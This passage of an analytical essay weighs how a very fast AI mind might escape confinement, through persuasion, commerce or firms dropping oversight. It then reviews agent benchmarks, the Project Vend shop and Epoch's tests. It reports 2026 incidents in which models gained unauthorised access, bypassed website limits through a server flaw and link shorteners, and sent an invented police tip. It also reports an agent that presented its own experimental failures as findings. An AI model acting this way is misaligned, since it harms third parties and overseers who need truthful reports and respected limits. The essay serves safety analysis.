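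An isolated mind might try to practise in a simulation, but Reed objects that it couldn't tell whether it was improving at the real task. For example, SWE-Bench is a test that uses problems from real software projects, and the projects' maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that its automatic grader accepts. A mind that practised against such a grader would partly learn to produce solutions that pass the grader but that maintainers would reject. Some information also doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has offered them. Reed has had a similar experience with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed spends weeks planning for each game, and the plans are useless after about five minutes of play.

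This argument is strong for business and politics but weak for mathematics, where Lean gives exact feedback inside the computer. Engineering falls between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs have learned to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation, which works because people understand the physics well. What the mind already knows also matters. Bostrom's emulation, for example, would remember a lifetime of dealing with people.

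A fast mind might not need to know everything in advance if it could learn quickly once it had contact with the world. Reed doubts that researchers in a datacentre could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They could test it on existing games and data, though, so this seems difficult rather than impossible. Learning from people would still happen at human speed. One copy would need a thousand hours to hold a thousand one-hour negotiations, but a thousand copies could hold them all in an hour if a thousand people agreed to talk.

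### From thought to access

A confined mind would need people to act for it or give it access before it could do anything outside its computer. It might sell its work, hire people or persuade them. People might also let it make decisions because it is useful.

The mind could most easily sell work that buyers could check. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day without understanding it, because Lean had checked the steps and they could confirm that it proved the right statement. Tests might show that a 17-million-line program could run a power station, but not that it did nothing else, so the buyer would have to trust whoever wrote it. Speed would let the mind produce more to sell, but a person or company would still have to hold the money, and buyers could insist on testing anything important before they used it.

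A fast mind with money could hire people, but they would work no faster than usual. Its speed would help it direct many of them at once. If a human manager can supervise ten people, a mind 10,000 times faster might supervise 100,000, provided it could pay them all. Workers and suppliers would also have to be willing to deal with it. Banks, laboratories and suppliers can ask who a customer is and what an order is for, and refuse if the answers are unsatisfactory.

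Vinge's prisoner escapes by persuasion. While a guard reads a 100-word message, a mind at 10,000 times human speed has about three days to prepare for the reply. But it learns about the guard only from what the guard writes, so it learns little if the guard writes little. If the guard waits until after a night's sleep to answer a request, the mind gets nine years to think but no new information, and the guard has a chance to ask a colleague. Companies already protect themselves against human fraudsters by requiring a second approval from somebody outside the conversation. Vinge's confidence that the prisoner would get out rests almost entirely on the difference in speed, but persuasion also depends on trust.

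People might also give a fast mind access without being persuaded by it. Vinge argued that strict rules would make an AI less capable, so competition would favour AIs with fewer rules. Suppose a firm's AI makes a decision in one minute and a manager takes an hour to check it. Without the check, the firm would decide 61 times as fast, so a rival that drops the check may take its customers. As the AI gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time, so speed can weaken oversight by giving firms more reason to drop it.

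*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this could spread through a whole society. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people could lose influence over both, even if no AI tried to take power. Each handover may require no more trust than a manager ordinarily puts in a tool that has worked well so far. The best time to intervene is before a handover, or while people still have the skills and staff to take the work back.

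An overseer could not follow all of a very fast mind's thinking. If it thought in words 10,000 times as fast as people read, reading one hour of its thoughts would take 417 days without sleep. Its payments, orders and requests for access would be easier to check, because people have to act on them. If somebody needs 30 seconds to reach the off switch, the mind has the equivalent of three and a half days to think, but that time is useless to it if it has no way to act. This is why titotal's point about discovering a rogue AI early matters. If hospitals and banks already depended on the mind's decisions, the person at the switch might not dare to turn it off.

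## AI agents given more time, tools and permissions

Researchers can experiment on today's AI agents, which are language models running in a loop, even though nobody can build a mind 10,000 times faster than a person. A developer can give the same model more time to think, faster hardware or better tools, and see which change helps most. The developer also decides which websites, accounts and machines the agent may use.

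### Longer thinking

Most leading models have an effort setting, which controls how much text the model writes for itself before it answers. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest setting to its highest adds 23 points to its score on Artificial Analysis' index, while the wait for an answer doubles about seven times. That is an average gain of a little over three points per doubling.

The last step up in thinking time can be poor value. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same index only at its maximum setting. At "xhigh" it scores three points lower and ties with its rivals at 62. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Astra at xhigh scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at its maximum, for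 about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI chose that comparison, and it involves two different models, so it is better evidence about prices than about thinking time.

A more skilled model often needs less thinking. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it told developers that the model at low or medium effort often beat earlier models at xhigh effort. OpenAI reports something similar for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

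On some tasks, extra thinking stops helping. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a small reasoning model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on 30 problems from a school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, and then levelled off. When they extended its thinking further, the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself.

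Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. Later that year, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, adding an irrelevant remark that there was a 61% chance the fruits were particular varieties. The longer some Claude models reasoned, the more often this remark misled them. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, a real predictor of grades, and more on weak predictors such as sleep and stress. Examples with the right answers mostly corrected this by giving the models information that longer reasoning couldn't supply about which facts mattered.

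### Better tools or a faster model

The table shows what happened when the same model got a new tool or better controls. OpenAI published the first two results in April 2025. The third comes from an experiment by the robotics group Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

| Model and task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, school mathematics competition | could run code | 92.7% | 99.5% |
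| o3, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | could run code and search the web | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standing three bottles upright with robot arms | better controls | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Letting models run code removed over 90% of the remaining errors in the mathematics competition, where a program can often check every case. It helped much less with the expert questions, even when combined with a search engine. Looking something up is only useful if the model can work out what to search for and how to use the answer.

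In the robot experiment, Astra at first had to wait for a new response from the model after almost every command. The new controls let it set the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The median time for an attempt fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72. With the old controls and a model running 2.5 times faster, the median attempt would have taken at least 6.6 minutes. The success rates are rough because Astra made only ten attempts with each set of controls, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between them only about one time in thirty.

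Fable 5.2's fast mode offers that 2.5-fold speed-up for $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A task that takes 41.5 minutes at maximum effort would take about 17 if the model spent the whole time writing. If it spent a fifth of the original 41.5 minutes waiting for websites and other programs, the task would take about 22. The customer gets the same work sooner, because fast mode doesn't change what the model can do.

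More tools can't always make up for missing skill. In a test reported by Laurente-Ticong, Artificial Analysis put nine models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot, with a separate program to keep it balanced. All nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse, but they could hardly grasp anything with its hands. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total.

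The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. People judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. In a new round, Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

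The agents in the new round also had better tools, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They could operate more than 30 professional programs through the usual windows and menus, and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both newer models and better tools. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had the new set-up, so the difference between them suggests that skill alone roughly doubled the success rate. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six, even with a day of computing time available for each.

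### Claude runs a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* calls the shopkeeper "Claudius". Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit by buying products people wanted from wholesalers and stocking the shop with them, and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. People from Andon Labs did the physical work, such as filling the shelves.

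Claudius had most of what a human shopkeeper needs, and it used some of it well. It found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru that cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into many discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. It also bought metal cubes that employees had asked for as a joke and sold them for less than it had paid.

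Claudius made these losses because it lacked commercial judgement and had trouble refusing people. The set-up was also partly to blame, because Claudius's notes were a poor way to track what each item had cost. None of the losses came from thinking too slowly. Claudius could have answered the Irn-Bru customer the next day and still made $85.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things at once. They replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a stock list showing what it had paid for each item, and better web search. A new rule required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius also got a colleague called Clothius, which designed merchandise, and a boss called Seymour Cash, another AI agent, which set targets and approved plans. The business expanded to New York and London.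 The Decoder reports that the business became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

The model and the tools improved together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but Anthropic names the rule about checking prices as one of the most useful changes. Before the rule, Claudius tended to offer a low price and an optimistic delivery date straight away. The slower, more careful routine was better for business. Customers waited longer and paid more, and the shop made money on what it sold.

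The boss, Seymour Cash, seems to have helped much less than a simple rule and a list of costs. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same kind of model as Claudius, so it probably had the same weaknesses. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

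The newer models still made odd decisions. An employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and its boss liked the idea until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic could have learned more about the upgrade's effects by running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools for a month, and then Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones.

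IntuitionLabs describes Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Every model can have the same tools, customers and starting money, which makes comparison easier. In the first version, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of about $2,200, while a person who tried it once ended with $844. But Claude's results varied enormously between runs, even though the model, its speed and its tools stayed the same. In its worst run, it misread the delivery schedule, decided to close the business, and tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

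### Businesses without an office full of customers

Andon Labs has also had models run a radio station, Andon FM. Ordinary users have begun to ask models to create whole companies. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, describes the result. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service called Prebid Brief, which would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects towns were planning before the towns asked for bids. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, compiled files on what equipment cities already owned, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

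Mollick's limit comes to four hours a year, so he was asking for $5,000 per hour of his own work. An agent's speed and stamina are most useful for reading the agendas of 201 governments, which would take a person weeks. The revenue depends on sales reps subscribing. They will want to see whether the information is right and arrives early enough to win them any contracts, and finding out could take months for a single project. Fable 5.2 does much better work than Sonnet 3.7 did, but customers take about as long to decide as they did before.

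### Work at Epoch AI

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

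Hong and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them so few tokens to think with that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart so crowded that readers would struggle to find the point, whereas a human designer had drawn a clean, simple one.

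A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

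Hong lists faults of judgement in models doing research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. A faster model would produce the same first attempt sooner. A larger thinking budget might help, but only if the model used the time to question its draft, which it is less likely to do if it already prefers its own work.

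This is one organisation's work, marked by its own staff, and 11 tasks is a small number, but other tests have given similar results. The Decoder describes a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that they could have found only by combining several documents. The cost ranged from about 4 cents to over $31 a task. thezvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model as very intelligent but with very little wisdom, and says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

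Agents' judgement can improve too. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points with a single new model.

### What an agent may do

More permissions make capable agents more useful but also let them do more damage. Network access lets an agent send data out, sign up for services and act on other people's computers. It also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions that the agent may follow. A credit card lets the agent waste or lose money. If it can delete a database or send a payment without approval, a mistake may be impossible to undo.

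Speed makes these mistakes more expensive. Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions an hour, a share $p$ of them are harmful, each harmful action costs $c$, and a person checks its work every $T$ hours. The expected damage between checks is

$$D = n\,p\,c\,T$$

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day. If one in 10,000 is a mistake that costs $500, and a person checks once a day, the expected damage is about $430 a day. If the agent works ten times faster and just as carefully, the expected damage rises to about $4,300 a day, unless the person checks ten times as often. But if all the damage comes from spending, a daily limit of $1,000 caps it at either speed. Hard limits appeal to developers because they don't depend on anyone keeping up with the agent, which Knight Capital's staff failed to do with its trading software. Requiring approval for irreversible actions works similarly,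 because a fast agent has to wait for the person just as a slow one does.

Limits also make an agent less useful, for example when it needs approval for every small transaction. So developers try to measure how far they can trust a model before they relax its limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents work around explicit refusals, take destructive actions, expose private data or exceed their permissions.

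### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, which gave the models access nobody had intended.

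Anthropic found two recurring problems in Claude's behavior. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company gave the evaluator METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic also paused some training and some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

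Anthropic then looked beyond cybersecurity tests and found more cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company said these actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of the cases. When a university's online tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculation. Mythos 5 twice accessed public data that normally costs money. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses.

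Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, because Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Users want Claude to persist in getting past a bug, but the same habit is a problem when the obstacle is a rule. In the university case, Claude's skill gave it access that nobody had meant to give it. A faster but less skilful model would have got the same error from the university's tool and probably stayed stuck.

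On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, while practising on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder with an invented sighting and sent it. This took hardly any skill. Claude's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention sending forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it. Anthropic didn't notice until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, and a simple ban on sending anything would have been safer.

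The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic moved some tests offline, dropped others, and added tools that detect and block unsafe behaviour on the web. These tools blocked all the reported cases, which is reassuring but limited evidence, since Anthropic already knew what to look for. The company is also fixing or removing training exercises that had rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. That may matter more in the long run, because a model that has learned to treat restrictions as puzzles will keep looking for gaps in them.

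Testing agents offline makes it easier for them to recognise a test, because an imitation of the internet is easier to spot than the real one. OpenAI points out that more capable models get better at noticing that a test is artificial, and may then behave differently. In the July incidents, by contrast, Claude was on the real internet and discounted signs that it was real. OpenAI still found that models which scored better in its tests tended to behave better in real use. It was surprised to find that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.
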